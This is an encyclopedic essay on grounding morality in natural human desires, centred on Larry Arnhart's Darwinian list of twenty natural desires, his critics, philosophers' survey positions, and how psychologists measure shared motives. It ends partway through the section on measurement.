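# Grounding moral facts in human desires, and whether science can settle moral questions

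## What the view claims

Some philosophers and scientists hold that the good for human beings is whatever satisfies the desires they have by nature. If they are right, moral claims are about what people want and which behaviour brings it about, and researchers can study both. The idea belongs to metaethics, the part of philosophy concerned with what moral claims mean, whether anything makes them true and how anyone could know them. A philosopher doing metaethics might ask what kind of fact, if any, the wrongness of lying would be, whereas whether lying is wrong is a question for ordinary ethics.

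Larry Arnhart, an American political scientist, gave the idea a Darwinian form in 1998 in SUNY Press' *Darwinian Natural Right*, where he argued that at least twenty desires occur in every human society because they have their roots in human biology. The reasoning, in Arnhart and in those who argue as he does, runs through five steps:

1. Human beings share certain desires, which evolution gave to the species as a whole.
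2. The good is what satisfies those desires, once people have corrected their mistakes about what they want and how to get it.
3. "You ought to do this" means that doing it serves desires of that kind.
4. The same account covers how people should treat one another.
5. Researchers can therefore test a moral claim, by studying what people desire and what the behaviour in question does.

Arnhart (2010) uses "desire" for every kind of "psychic impulse or inclination", so the word covers hunger, ambition, love for a child and even inclinations a person has hardly noticed.

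### One claim taken through the steps

To explain why one ought to keep one's promises, a defender of the view begins with the desires that promising serves. People want friends, they want their children safe, they want to trade and make plans, and they want others to think well of them. Arnhart's list of desires includes "parental care" and "social status", according to the Mises Review (2005). Evolution offers a reason why such desires would be common. As *Strauss, Darwinism, and Natural Right* summarises the biology, human beings have come to want to help relatives because they share genes, and outsiders because cooperation often benefits both sides. People experience this helping as worth doing for its own sake, not as a calculation of genetic advantage, and so it becomes one of their ends.

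Desires can also mislead us. Suppose Anna has promised to help a friend move house but, on the morning, would rather stay in bed. She also wants the friendship, and she may have misjudged how much the friend is relying on her or how she will feel about it next week. Her good is what would satisfy her desires as a whole once she had corrected such errors. For Arnhart, working this out is the job of prudence, the use of reason to satisfy desires in a way that is "coherent and harmonious over a whole life". Telling Anna that she ought to get up then means telling her that getting up serves the desires she would keep on reflection. A doctor's "you ought to take this with food" likewise depends on the patient's wanting to get well.

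The view has more trouble explaining Anna's obligation to her friend. Most people think that Anna owes her the help, and would owe it even if breaking her word did Anna no harm. A promise to a dying man that nobody else heard shows the difficulty, because no reputation is at stake and the man will never know. A defender can reply that concern for others is one of the natural desires, so Anna cares about other people directly. Or the defender can argue that promising serves everyone's desires, including Anna's, only if people keep their word when nobody is watching. Both replies need premises that the argument about Anna's own good did not. The first needs a premise about how much she cares, and the second needs one about why she should support the practice when breaking her word would benefit her.

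If the argument survives this, the claim about promises is open to research. Anthropologists could look for a society whose members do not mind betrayal. Psychologists and economists could compare trust, trade and friendship in places where people keep their promises and places where they do not. The evidence might count against the claim or show that it needs amending. If enforcing a promise extracted by blackmail frustrates everyone's desires except the blackmailer's, for example, the rule needs an exception. The evidence might also leave much to local custom. Arnhart, in *Defending Darwinian Conservatism*, describes a hierarchy in which nature limits custom, and nature and custom together limit prudence. By his standard, societies can differ over handshakes, oaths and written contracts, but a society in which nobody could rely on anybody's word would be worse. It is uncertain how strict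 that standard is, and the Mises Review's critic complained that Arnhart had not made clear how pressing he takes the demands of biology to be.

### Moral facts and natural facts

A moral fact is whatever makes a moral claim, such as "cruelty is wrong", true. Moral facts are normative, meaning they concern what ought to be or what there is reason to do, and not only what is. A natural fact is the kind of fact that empirical methods can discover, such as the boiling point of water or the divorce rate in Norway.

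According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006, revised 2024), moral naturalism is the view that moral facts are natural facts and are stance-independent, meaning that they do not depend on anyone's beliefs or attitudes. The mass of the Moon is stance-independent, unlike the popularity of a song. In the same entry, moral realism is the view that moral principles are stance-independent, so that morality is a matter of fact and not of opinion. Naturalists in this sense disagree with supernaturalists, who usually trace moral facts to God, and with non-naturalists, who think that moral facts are neither natural nor divine but a kind of their own. They also disagree with anti-realists, who do not believe in stance-independent moral facts.

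The argument from desire does not fit neatly with these definitions, because desires are attitudes, and so a moral fact that consists in what people desire depends on attitudes. Finlay (2007), in *Four Faces of Moral Realism*, separates four questions on which a philosopher can be a realist: whether moral claims have truth values that do not depend on what anyone thinks of those claims, whether there are moral facts for them to describe, whether those facts are independent of everyone's attitudes, and whether morality has authority over people whatever they want. A defender of the argument from desire can answer yes to the first two, because keeping promises either serves human desires or does not, whatever people believe about it. The answer to the third seems to be no, and so does the answer to the fourth, unless the desires are ones that everyone has. Finlay puts the philosopher Michael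 Smith, who ties moral facts to attitudes, in a similar position, but still counts Smith's theory as a form of naturalism.

On this looser usage, moral naturalism requires only that moral facts exist and are natural. The Stanford entry comes close to this usage too. It lists Mark Schroeder's proposal as one way to make normativity natural. He proposes that a person has a reason to do something if doing it will help satisfy one of their desires. Other naturalists do not ground moral facts in desire. David Copp identifies being good with being conducive to social cooperation. Rosalind Hursthouse, who follows Aristotle, starts from four ends that she finds in human life: survival, reproduction, enjoyment together with freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the group.

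The word "natural" is also hard to define. Philosophers usually define natural facts as the ones that scientific methods reveal, but the Stanford entry describes problems with attempts to make this more precise. One proposal counts a fact as natural if it can be part of a causal explanation of people's experiences. But a god might cause experiences too, and adding "unless the fact is supernatural" assumes the distinction that the definition should supply. Defining natural facts as whatever science discovers leaves open which methods are scientific, and philosophers of science have never agreed on that. It also replaces a question about what moral facts are with a question about how people know them. Russ Shafer-Landau, for example, holds that natural facts entirely constitute moral facts, yet calls himself a non-naturalist because he thinks that people know moral truths by intuition and reflection.

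*Naturalizing Ethics* (Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong 2016) points out that physics has made "natural" harder to define. In a world that ran on Newton's laws and Darwin's theory, "natural" could mean whatever those theories allow. Physicists now work with quantum indeterminacy and, in string theory, with at least ten dimensions of space, so what counts as natural changes as science does. This does little to threaten the claim that desires are natural, since psychologists and anthropologists study them by ordinary means and they qualify under any of these definitions. It matters more for words such as "mistaken" and "harmonious", on which the argument also relies. If those words turn out to be normative, a defender must still explain how science could apply them.

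### Three meanings of a "science of morality"

People arguing about whether science can settle moral questions often conflate three claims. One is that science can explain why people hold their moral beliefs. Evolutionary biology may explain why most people feel guilty when they break a promise, and anthropology may explain why some promises are more binding in one place than in another. Flanagan and colleagues call this the "descriptive-genealogical" part of ethics, and they caution that explaining a belief does not justify it. In their example, the thought that Santa Claus will bring coal to badly behaved children may well motivate a child, but a sensible adult should not believe it.

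A different claim, which hardly anyone disputes, is that science finds the means to ends people have already chosen. Medicine works like this, and so does research on whether longer prison sentences reduce crime or which habits keep marriages together. Such findings can also lead people to change an aim, when they learn that it is impossible or spoils something they want more. Flanagan and colleagues make this point about the aims of inquiry, the more specific of which people can revise as they learn how their minds work.

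The dispute is over a stronger claim, that science can settle questions about the ends themselves, such as whether loyalty matters more than truthfulness or how much a stranger's suffering should weigh against a friend's convenience. The neuroscientist Sam Harris has defended a version of this claim based on well-being. The argument from desire reaches it by identifying the good with the satisfaction of natural desires. If the two are the same, discovering what people naturally desire is enough to discover the ends. If they are different, research can show what people want but leaves open whether they should want it, as G. E. Moore argued in 1903.

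Flanagan and colleagues hold a weaker form of naturalism. They agree with Arnhart that human needs and desires supply the standards of ethics, but they deny that anyone can prove a moral norm from descriptive facts, and add that no important moral philosopher has thought this possible. They look instead for norms that are reasonable in the way a well-supported hypothesis is. Arnhart takes the natural desires to yield a universal standard for judging societies, while Flanagan and colleagues defend what they call pluralistic relativism. Part of the disagreement is empirical, because it depends on how many moral questions people's shared desires leave undecided.

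### Ancestry

The view is much older than evolutionary biology. Aristotle, as Arnhart (2010) reads him, identified the human good with happiness, and happiness with the harmonious satisfaction of natural desires over a complete life. The philosopher John Hare objects that Arnhart's version leaves out the theology on which Aristotle's ethics rests. In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas connected natural law with natural human inclinations and held that a thing is good insofar as it is desirable, a principle central to Arnhart's (2008) own account. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), gave up on a single highest good. He argued that people call good whatever they desire, and that they have reason to accept rules of peace because they want to stay alive. David Hume traced morality to sentiment in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), which also contains his remark on the gap between "is"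 and "ought" that critics now cite against the view. Charles Darwin, in a passage of *The Descent of Man* (1871) that Flanagan and colleagues quote, explained conscience as the product of social instincts that natural selection had favoured and that praise, blame, reason, religion and habit then shaped. The biologist E. O. Wilson went further in 1975, proposing that ethics be "removed temporarily from the hands of the philosophers and biologicized" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*).

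### Where philosophers stand

The Stanford entry on moral naturalism calls it perhaps the most popular view in metaethics, and explains its appeal by the popularity of the two beliefs it combines, that everything is natural and that there are moral facts. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give some support to this. In 2020 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, surveyed philosophers who publish in English or teach in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 of them responded, about 23 per cent of those it approached. Of those who answered the question on metaethics, 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 per cent towards anti-realism. On naturalism as a general approach to philosophy, 50 per cent were for and 31 per cent against.

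A more detailed question, which 1,024 people answered, split the field further. Naturalist realism was the most popular view, with 32 per cent, followed by non-naturalism with 27 per cent. Another 21 per cent favoured constructivism, the view that moral truths come from some procedure or point of view of people who value things. Expressivism, the view that moral sentences are used to express attitudes, not to describe facts, had 11 per cent. Error theory, the view that moral claims are meant to state facts but fail to do so, had 5 per cent. Among those who chose one of the listed answers, 39 per cent of specialists in metaethics favoured non-naturalism, compared with 29 per cent of other philosophers.

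The survey did not ask about the argument from desire, and its brief labels leave some doubt about which options a defender would choose. Two questions, on practical reason and well-being, come closer. On practical reason, 31 per cent of respondents favoured the Humean view, which ties reasons for action to desires, against 39 per cent for an Aristotelian view and 19 per cent for a Kantian one. On well-being, 19 per cent said it consists in the satisfaction of desire, while 53 per cent preferred an "objective list", on which some things make a life go well whether or not the person wants them. Well-being is only part of what "the good" covers, but for that part, most of the philosophers who answered reject the argument's equation of the good with the satisfaction of desire.

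## Arnhart's twenty natural desires

Anyone who equates the good with the satisfaction of natural desires has to say which desires those are. Arnhart has given the most explicit answer, in *Darwinian Natural Right* (1998), *Darwinian Conservatism* (2005), and many posts on his blog. "Natural right" is an old term for what is right by nature, as opposed to what is right only by law or custom. Arnhart thinks we can use Darwinian biology to work out what is right by nature, because biologists can find out what humans, as a species, tend to want.

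### What is on the list

Arnhart (2016) writes in *Stephen Sanderson and the Twenty Natural Desires of Evolved Human Nature* that human beings generally desire a complete life, parental care, sexual identity, sexual mating, familial bonding, friendship, social ranking, justice as reciprocity, political rule, war, health, beauty, property, speech, practical habituation, practical reasoning, practical arts, aesthetic pleasure, religious understanding and intellectual understanding. "Practical habituation" is the forming of habits, and "practical arts" are the skills people use to make and do things.

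Arnhart claims that each of the twenty desires occurs in every human society. Each evolved by natural selection, and the pattern developed among the hunter-gatherers of the Pleistocene, which he dates from about 1.6 million years ago to the invention of agriculture about 11,000 years ago. Each depends on physiological mechanisms in the brain. Together, the desires limit how far societies can differ but leave them room to adapt to very different surroundings. A desire that failed one of these tests would not belong on the list, so an anthropologist or a neuroscientist could in principle show that one should be removed.

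Arnhart's claims about natural desires hold generally for societies, and any individual may be an exception. *A Response to Rob Schebel on Is/Ought* (Arnhart, 2008) uses the example of sex. A few people have little or no sex drive, interest in sex rises and falls over a lifetime, and extreme hardship can suppress it in anyone. Most adults still want sex under normal conditions, which is why every society needs rules about it. Arnhart finds a similar distinction in Aquinas, who separated the inclinations humans share with other animals from those specific to humans and those specific to one person's temperament. Arnhart (2011) writes that marriage is not natural for someone whose temperament inclines them to celibacy. The list is therefore a better guide for a legislator than for any one person, who may lack some of the desires on it.

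### The evidence Arnhart cites

Anthropologists have identified hundreds of human universals, which Arnhart believes cluster around his twenty desires. He adds that psychologists who study motivation treat the twenty as basic motives, and that people name them in surveys about what matters most in life. He also says that Aristotle mentions all twenty in the *Nicomachean Ethics* and the *Rhetoric* when reviewing common opinions about what is desirable, and that the contemporary philosopher Martha Nussbaum includes them among the basic human functions.

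The philosophers add less support than the anthropologists and psychologists. Nussbaum works in Aristotle's tradition, so her agreement with him is not independent support. Aristotle's readers also draw different lists from him. The philosophers Douglas Rasmussen and Douglas Den Uyl, like Arnhart, rely mainly on the *Rhetoric*, as Arnhart (2010) points out in *Aristotelian Liberalism (3)*, but they list ten goods: moral virtue, practical wisdom, health, pleasure, knowledge, creativity, the company of others, the appreciation of beauty, leisure and self-esteem. Their list includes leisure and self-esteem, which Arnhart omits, and leaves out parental care, religion and war, which he includes. If careful readers can sort the same book so differently, the number of desires and the boundaries between them must depend partly on who does the sorting.

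The desire for a complete and healthy life shows how evidence can bear on a single item in Arnhart's list. In the 1960s the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that foragers had lived in the "original affluent society", because they wanted little and could get it with a few hours' work a week. Arnhart (2016), in *The Natural Desire for a Complete and Healthy Life*, answers with later surveys by the anthropologists David Kaplan and Robert Kelly. Sahlins had counted the hours people spent finding food, but not those spent cooking it, mending tools and building huts. The !Kung of southern Africa, often cited as an example of easy living, lost many children, died young and showed stunted growth. Foragers have also often been eager to get steel tools, rifles and aluminium pots. Arnhart concludes that foragers were not content with the little they had.

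The means of satisfying the desire vary, as Arnhart expects. In Lewis Binford's 2001 survey of some 340 foraging societies, gathered plants supply more than half the diet within 30 degrees of the equator, whereas hunting and fishing supply over 90 per cent of it between 46 and 60 degrees latitude.

These studies seriously undermine Sahlins's picture but do not quite establish Arnhart's. The sociologist Stephen Sanderson, whose *Human Nature and the Evolution of Society* (2014) Arnhart considers a better survey of the evidence than his own, reports the appetite for modern technology. Yet he also writes that foragers often prefer foraging because it is an easier life, and that people have "no inherent desire to advance their level of technology". People can want both steel axes and an easy life, so these claims need not contradict each other, though Arnhart thinks they do. But a wish for an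 easy life is a wish for leisure, which is not among Arnhart's twenty desires.

### A standard for judging societies

Arnhart holds that the good is the desirable, so a social practice is good insofar as it satisfies the natural desires and bad insofar as it frustrates them. That premise is disputed, but if it is granted, some moral judgements follow fairly directly from research. The psychologist Harry Harlow reared young monkeys with artificial mothers made of wire, and the monkeys became severely disturbed, much as children do in orphanages without maternal care. Sanderson calls such behaviour "dysfunctional", though in the same book he warns readers not to draw moral conclusions from biology. Arnhart thinks the word is already a value judgement, and a justified one, because children whose need for care goes unmet are unlikely to become happy adults. He also condemns slavery because it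 frustrates natural desires.

Arnhart also uses the standard to rank political systems. He argues that modern liberal society is the best so far because it has satisfied the natural desires more fully, and for more people, than any other. By the same argument, as Cato Unbound's *Reflections on Arnhart’s Darwinian Liberalism* (2010) summarises it, utopian socialism and communitarianism are either impossible or possible only through relentless repression.

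Ranking regimes is much harder than condemning an orphanage that gives children no care. Those children lack one thing that nearly all children need, and nobody has to weigh it against anything else. Regimes trade off some desires against others, and some people's desires against other people's. A list of twenty desires without weights cannot settle whether a society with more friendship and less property is doing better or worse than its neighbour. The list is also hard to apply to moderate proposals. David Gordon, in the Mises Review's *Darwinian Conservatism, by Larry Arnhart* (2005), asks whether human nature rules out John Rawls's theory of justice, which permits inequalities that benefit the worst-off class, and finds no clear answer. The standard seems to work best against extreme schemes, such as abolishing the family, but most political argument is not about those.

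### When desires conflict

Arnhart and Sanderson agree that nobody can satisfy all the natural desires, even over a whole life. People have to rank them, and temperament affects how they do it. Sanderson's example is Albert Einstein, who said that he did not need money, power or fame, only his sailing boat, his violin and physics. Einstein put intellectual understanding above almost everything else. Arnhart takes the example to show why people need good habits and practical reasoning, since Einstein had to arrange his life around his strongest desires.

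In Arnhart's theory, prudence arranges desires by determining how to express each one in particular circumstances and by settling conflicts between them. According to Arnhart, people reach different answers because their circumstances and desires differ, and because their beliefs about both are fallible. When parents agree to medical treatment for a child, for example, their desire for the child to do well sets the goal, and their beliefs about health and the treatment determine what they do. Other parents with the same desire but different beliefs might refuse.

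Arnhart does not think any formula could replace this kind of judgement. He rejects the search for a universal principle, whether Kant's or the utilitarians', that would resolve every moral conflict, and he expects some conflicts to be tragic, with no resolution that satisfies everyone. Rob Schebel, a reader of his blog, replied that if prudence has to decide which desires to indulge and how far, then Arnhart really regards prudence, not desire, as the basis of the good. In *Was Thomas Aquinas a Sociobiologist?*, the philosopher Craig Boyd (2004) also criticises how Arnhart relates reason to desire, but he thinks Arnhart has left reason with nothing to do except serve the desires, as in Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions. He repeats Mary Midgley's question of how a slave with many masters is to know which one to obey.

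Arnhart's best answer is in *Conservatives (Still) Need Charles Darwin* (2025), where he discusses Hume and Adam Smith. He argues that reason does more than find ways to satisfy desires, because people can also examine their own sentiments. They can ask whether their feelings contradict one another, depend on false beliefs, or lead to happiness when acted on. Answering these questions requires no value from outside the person's own psychology. This partly answers Midgley, since it explains how Einstein could have ranked his desires badly, for example by chasing fame he would not have enjoyed. But these questions do not show what would be wrong with a man of consistent feelings and accurate beliefs who ranked the desire to dominate as high as Einstein ranked physics. To reject that ranking, Arnhart must either exclude some desires or appeal to the interests of other people.

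### Sanderson's fourteen and the later revisions

Sanderson accepts Arnhart's list as a description of the main features of human nature, but he offers a shorter version with fourteen items. Arnhart saw no justification for the omissions, since all seven missing desires appear somewhere in Sanderson's writing, and Sanderson says that friendship and intellectual understanding could be added. Arnhart did accept one addition, ethnic identity, and kept the total at twenty by merging a complete life with health. In *The Darwinian Evolution of Russell Kirk's Permanent Things* (2025) he gives another list of twenty. Apart from small changes of wording, the versions differ as follows.

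| Earlier list | Sanderson, 2014 | Arnhart, 2016 | Arnhart, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a complete life; health | a complete and long life; health | a healthy life | a complete life; health |
| friendship | omitted | friendship | friendship |
| justice as reciprocity | reciprocal exchange | justice as reciprocity | justice as reciprocity |
| property | wealth | property | property |
| war | omitted | war | courage in war |
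| speech | omitted | speech | language and storytelling |
| practical habituation | omitted | practical habituation | omitted |
| practical reasoning; practical arts; intellectual understanding | omitted | all three | all three |
| not listed | ethnic identity | ethnic identity | not listed |
| not listed | not listed | not listed | freedom from oppressive domination |

Arnhart has always said there are "at least" twenty natural desires, so he can add to the list consistently, and an empirical theory should be open to revision in light of a colleague's work. It is less clear what evidence prompted the latest changes. Arnhart added ethnic identity at Sanderson's suggestion and has since removed it. The addition of freedom from domination is more significant, because it supports a political conclusion he already held. In a 2007 speech he defended constitutional government partly on the ground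 that the subordinate many have an evolved desire to be free from exploitation, yet that desire was not in his 2016 list. A critic could reasonably worry that a writer's politics partly determine which desires he notices. Arnhart could reply that the order of discovery does not matter if the desire is really universal, which would have to be checked against the anthropological record.

### Why war is on the list

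War has been the most troublesome item on Arnhart's list. *The Desire for War* (2006) quotes a definition in which people desire war "when they think it will advance their group in conflicts with other ...", and Arnhart names fear, interest and honour as their motives for fighting. In war, people show cruelty towards their enemies, but also courage and loyalty to their own side.

The evolutionary explanation comes from Darwin. In *The Descent of Man* he argued that if two tribes competed, the one with more courageous, sympathetic and faithful members would win, other things being equal. The traits that make people good companions would then have spread partly because they helped groups fight. Arnhart also cites work by the political scientist Dominic Johnson. In war-game experiments, men tended to be overconfident in ways that inclined them to launch unprovoked attacks. Johnson's computer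 simulations of human evolution suggested that, where groups competed for scarce resources, a disposition to heroic sacrifice could have spread because groups with braver members beat the others.

This partly explains why people are willing to fight, but it does not show that they desire war in the way they desire friendship. By Arnhart's definition, the desire for war depends on a belief that war will help the group, and people who could get the same security or territory without fighting would, in most cases, have lost nothing they wanted. War looks more like a means to these ends, though honour may be an exception, since a warrior who wants glory may need an actual war. In 2016 Schebel cited the psychologist Steven Pinker's evidence that violence has declined over history, and asked why such a malleable desire should count as universal. Arnhart agreed that violence had declined and that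 the desire was malleable, but expected that people would always want war when fear, interest or honour moved them to fight for their community. That prediction may be right, but it would also hold if war were only a means that people keep finding reasons to use.

### Which desires count

In his comments on Arnhart's *Moving from "Is" to "Ought"* (2008), Schebel asked more generally what standard Arnhart had used to pick his twenty desires and leave out others. People also want to hurt others, cheat on their partners, wield power unjustly and sometimes kill their own children. It seemed the standard could not be desire itself, because Arnhart was choosing among desires.

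Arnhart first replied that he had not ignored such desires. War was on the list, and he had written at length about infanticide, infidelity, tyranny and psychopaths. Schebel answered that he knew Arnhart discussed wicked desires, but wanted to know why satisfying them was not part of the good.

Two years later Arnhart supplied a criterion for natural desires, which he said had been implicit all along. It comes from Hume's *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, where personal merit consists in qualities of mind that are "useful or agreeable to the person himself or to others". Justice is useful to others, prudence is useful to oneself, wit is agreeable to others and a proper pride is agreeable to oneself. An impartial observer takes pleasure in such qualities and esteems them as virtues. According to *20 Natural Desires* (2010), the natural desires are those whose satisfaction is useful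 or agreeable in this way, and the list "generally excludes" desires that are harmful or disagreeable to oneself or others. Arnhart conceded that most of the twenty have a dark side, and that cruelty and exploitation often arise from the desires for status and war.

This answer is reasonable, but it changes the theory. Satisfying the desire to rule is often agreeable to the ruler and harmful to the ruled, so the desire meets both the test for inclusion and the condition for exclusion. The same is true of cruelty, since the cruel enjoy it. To separate the two, Arnhart has to rely on the impartial observer, who presumably approves of some ambition and no cruelty. A desire then counts towards the good not only because it is natural but also because an impartial observer would approve of it. By 2016 he had written this condition into his principle, so that ethics is natural insofar as it satisfies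 natural desires that "naturally win social approval". The criterion may also explain why war sometimes appears as "courage in war", since most people admire courage, even in an enemy, but hardly anyone admires war as such.

A defender could accept all this and still claim that the subject is empirical, because approval is also a psychological fact. Researchers can study which desires people approve of, and whether they still approve when they have nothing at stake. This defence works only if "impartial" describes a state people can be in, such as having no stake in the outcome. If it means giving everyone's interests their proper weight, researchers must assume a moral standard before they begin the study.

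In *Review of Darwinian Natural Right*, the philosopher Evan Fales (2002) distinguishes felt desires, such as hunger, from desiderata, the things an organism should have in order to flourish. A plant has desiderata, such as water and sunshine, though it feels nothing. People often fail to want what would help them flourish, and want things that harm them. Fales thinks desiderata were at work from the start, shaping morality and determining which desires it would be good to feel. Arnhart's very broad use of "desire" makes this harder to see, because an inclination that nobody has noticed is already close to a need. If Fales is right, flourishing determines which desires count, and the claim that the good is the desirable only roughly approximates a different theory, closer to Aristotle's. Fales sees this as improving Arnhart's theory, not refuting it, since he thinks Arnhart is on the right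 track.

### Why the good is not reproduction

An anonymous commenter on the 2016 list asked Arnhart to consider why natural desires exist at all. They exist because people who had them left more descendants in the conditions in which the desires evolved, so they are rough proxies for survival and reproduction. Why, then, should the good be satisfying these desires rather than surviving and reproducing? If the good were survival and reproduction, modern liberal societies would do badly, since many of them have too few births to replace their populations, however content their citizens may be.

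The objection depends on a distinction biologists make between two kinds of cause. The proximate cause of a behaviour is what moves the organism to act now, such as hunger or affection. The ultimate cause is the evolutionary reason why organisms of that kind have such a motive. A mother feeds her baby because she loves it, and mothers love their babies because ancestors who did so had more surviving children. Both explanations can be true. *Strauss, Darwinism, and Natural Right* points out that an inclination can serve genetic fitness only because the organism spontaneously pursues what it is inclined toward.

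Arnhart replied that what is good for people depends on their proximate motives, not on ultimate causes. Low birth rates can therefore be consistent with satisfying the desire for parental care. In industrial societies a child's success depends on long and expensive education, so some parents choose to invest heavily in a few children rather than thinly in many. He also noted that birth rates vary a good deal, and that low fertility before the Second World War gave way to a baby boom after it. He asked how anyone could persuade people that what made them and their children miserable was good for them because it maximised their reproductive fitness. He thought a rule to reproduce regardless of the effect on happiness would be a strange kind of Kantian ethics.

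The reply succeeds against the objection as stated. Knowing why people want something does not give them a reason to want its evolutionary cause instead, and hardly anyone wants reproductive fitness for its own sake. Another commenter suggested, as a compromise, that people should maximise reproduction while respecting their natural desires, but he gave no reason to include reproduction beyond what parents already want.

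If, as this reply holds, evolutionary origins do not determine what is good, it is hard to see what Darwin adds to the moral argument. Gordon raised this question in the Mises Review, observing that people knew they had a nature long before Darwin. The philosopher Logan Paul Gage makes the same complaint in *Darwin Knows Best*. He quotes *Darwinian Conservatism*, in which Arnhart grants that what is naturally good for men and women depends on their biology "regardless of whether that biological nature is eternal or evolved". Even a creationist, Gage says, could appeal to the same facts. Evolutionary history is still relevant, because a desire with a long one is less likely to be a product of one culture and may be harder for reformers to remove. This gives us reason to believe that the desire is widespread and persistent, but not that satisfying it is good.

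### Thomist critics

Boyd, a Thomist, or follower of Aquinas, thinks that Arnhart has left out the most important goods. Aquinas described three levels of natural inclination. Human beings, like everything else, tend to preserve themselves; like other animals, they mate and rear their young; and as rational beings, they are inclined to know the truth about God and to live in society. Boyd accepts that biology can account for the first two levels, but he argues that truth, virtue and God are goods of reason itself, which harmony among bodily desires could not supply. He calls Arnhart's version "Thomistic emotivism", meaning that it makes inclination the source of all action and limits reason to drawing up rules.

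In *The Darwinian Biology of Thomistic Natural Law* (2008), Arnhart replies that Boyd confuses natural law with divine law. For Aquinas, natural law guides people towards happiness on earth, and only revelation can guide them to happiness in heaven. Arnhart argues that the unique human capacity to reason is part of our animal nature and arises from the brain. The wish to know God is therefore also a natural desire, an extension of the wish to find causes, and his list included religious understanding from the beginning. Arnhart (2009) made the same reply to the theologian Stephen Pope, adding that the list also included practical reasoning and intellectual understanding.

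The goods Boyd found missing are on Arnhart's list, at least under some description, but the two understand them differently. For Boyd the good is to know the truth about God, so someone content with a false religion has only an apparent good. Arnhart counts religious understanding as a good because people desire it, and he thinks that neither believers nor sceptics can refute the other side. The desire therefore belongs on his list whether or not God exists. A Thomist cannot accept that, but Arnhart only needs to be able to say that his theory resembles Aquinas's at the lower levels.

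According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, 8.2, “Evolution and Reducing the Moral Demand”*, Hare objects that the twenty desires do not include disinterested benevolence or love of one's enemies, so Arnhart's theory cannot count fulfilling those as good. The list also omits admiration for exceptionally good people and the wish to live up to an ideal, which seem at least as common as the desire for war. Arnhart could add these two more easily than love of enemies, which few people feel.

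### Natural ends without a cosmic order

Gage raises a deeper objection about human nature. In the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas, each species has an essence, a fixed form that makes its members what they are and determines what counts as a good specimen. Darwin treated species as groupings that naturalists make for convenience, with no fixed boundary between a species and a variety. Gage argues that without essences, nobody can tell whether an unusual organism is defective or at "the cutting edge of evolution", and we have no basis for preferring marriage to rape if both have evolutionary roots. Some scientists have argued that rape is an evolved reproductive strategy.

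Arnhart answers the problem of essences by saying that human nature need only be enduring, not eternal. This seems enough for judging the lives of people now, because a doctor can tell a healthy heart from a diseased one without supposing that hearts will never change. Arnhart also does not need to know how humans will evolve to decide that a neglected child is doing badly, because he judges by the child's prospects of happiness, not its reproductive success. Rape is a harder case. Arnhart can exclude it by Hume's criterion, as a desire whose satisfaction harms others, but he cannot exclude it as unnatural, and Gage is right to that extent.

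Arnhart defends this position in two posts from July 2025. In one, he argues that the conservative writer Russell Kirk, whom he had thought believed in an eternal moral order, sometimes derived enduring standards from human nature alone. Kirk wrote that "the norm for the wasp or the snake is not the norm for man". Arnhart finds a similar three-level scheme in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, with human nature at the base, then traditions, then the judgements of individuals who criticise and improve them.

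The other post, *Darwinian Conservatism Supports Emergent Complexity and Immanent Teleology* (2025), is a reply to the philosopher Robert Koons, who had argued that modern science leaves no room for purposes in nature. Arnhart distinguishes cosmic teleology, the idea that the universe as a whole has a purpose, from immanent teleology, the idea that living things have ends of their own. Darwin rejected cosmic teleology, but biologists still describe goal-directed behaviour when they say that a mammal is adapted to care for its young. When the botanist Asa Gray credited Darwin with bringing teleology back into natural science, Darwin wrote that the remark especially pleased him. Gage cites Darwin's protest against Gray's view that a creator had guided evolution. The two reactions are consistent because Darwin could welcome explanations of what organs and instincts are for while denying that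 anyone had planned them.

Koons's objection therefore fails if it is only that biology has no place for ends. Even Boyd quotes a joke about a biologist who denounces teleology and then leaves to see the dentist, who treats teeth as having a function. But an organism's ends are not automatically good. Gage quotes the political scientist John West's observation that infanticide is as natural as parental love, and some killing of infants may well be as goal-directed as feeding them. Immanent teleology shows that organisms have ends, but Arnhart still needs Hume's criterion, or something like it, to choose among them.

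It also does not show that human beings ought to keep the ends they have. In 2008 Schebel asked why what is desirable now should be superior to what could become desirable if biotechnology altered human nature. Arnhart answered that complex traits depend on so many genes and so much experience that precise redesign would be very difficult, and that people would use the technology to pursue desires they already have, such as the wish for healthy and happy children. Gage thinks this underrates what may become possible, and notes that some changes, such as lowering male aggression, would not require a complete redesign. An anonymous commenter on the Kirk post went further, saying that on Arnhart's premises nobody could truly say that human nature should persist. Arnhart replied that his morality belongs to anthropology, not cosmology, and rests on hypothetical imperatives, which are claims about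 what people should do given what they want. By that standard, present-day parents could object to a change that would make their children indifferent to them, though the children, once changed, would have no such complaint.

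## How far human desires are shared

Arnhart's argument relies on desires that occur in every human society. Psychologists and anthropologists study whether such desires exist and how strong they are in different places. Their findings depend a good deal on method, because nobody can observe a desire directly.

### Measuring a motive

Researchers usually study how far desires are shared by asking people about them. The Fundamental Social Motives Inventory, a questionnaire that American psychologists published in 2016, contains 66 statements about seven motives: protecting oneself, avoiding disease, belonging and friendship, status, finding a mate, keeping a mate and caring for kin. The psychologists chose these motives because they correspond to problems that human ancestors faced repeatedly. Participants rate their agreement from 1 to 7 with statements such as "Caring for family members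 is important to me" and "I want to be in a position of leadership."

People may flatter themselves in their answers, and those in some countries may agree more readily with any statement. Ko, Pick and colleagues, in *Family Matters*, accept that dishonesty and self-delusion are problems, but argue that people can report what preoccupies them even if they cannot say why. A man may know that he spends hours worrying about status without connecting this to his chances of finding a mate. Arnhart grounds the good in proximate motives, so what preoccupies people matters more to his argument than why it does.

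The wording of a question can also mislead. In 1989 the psychologist David Buss asked people in 37 cultures how important "good financial prospects" were in a partner. Walter, Conroy-Beam and colleagues point out in *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Across 45 Countries* (2020) that a low score could mean either that a person did not care about a partner's wealth or that they preferred someone of modest means. Their own scale instead ran from very poor prospects to very good ones.

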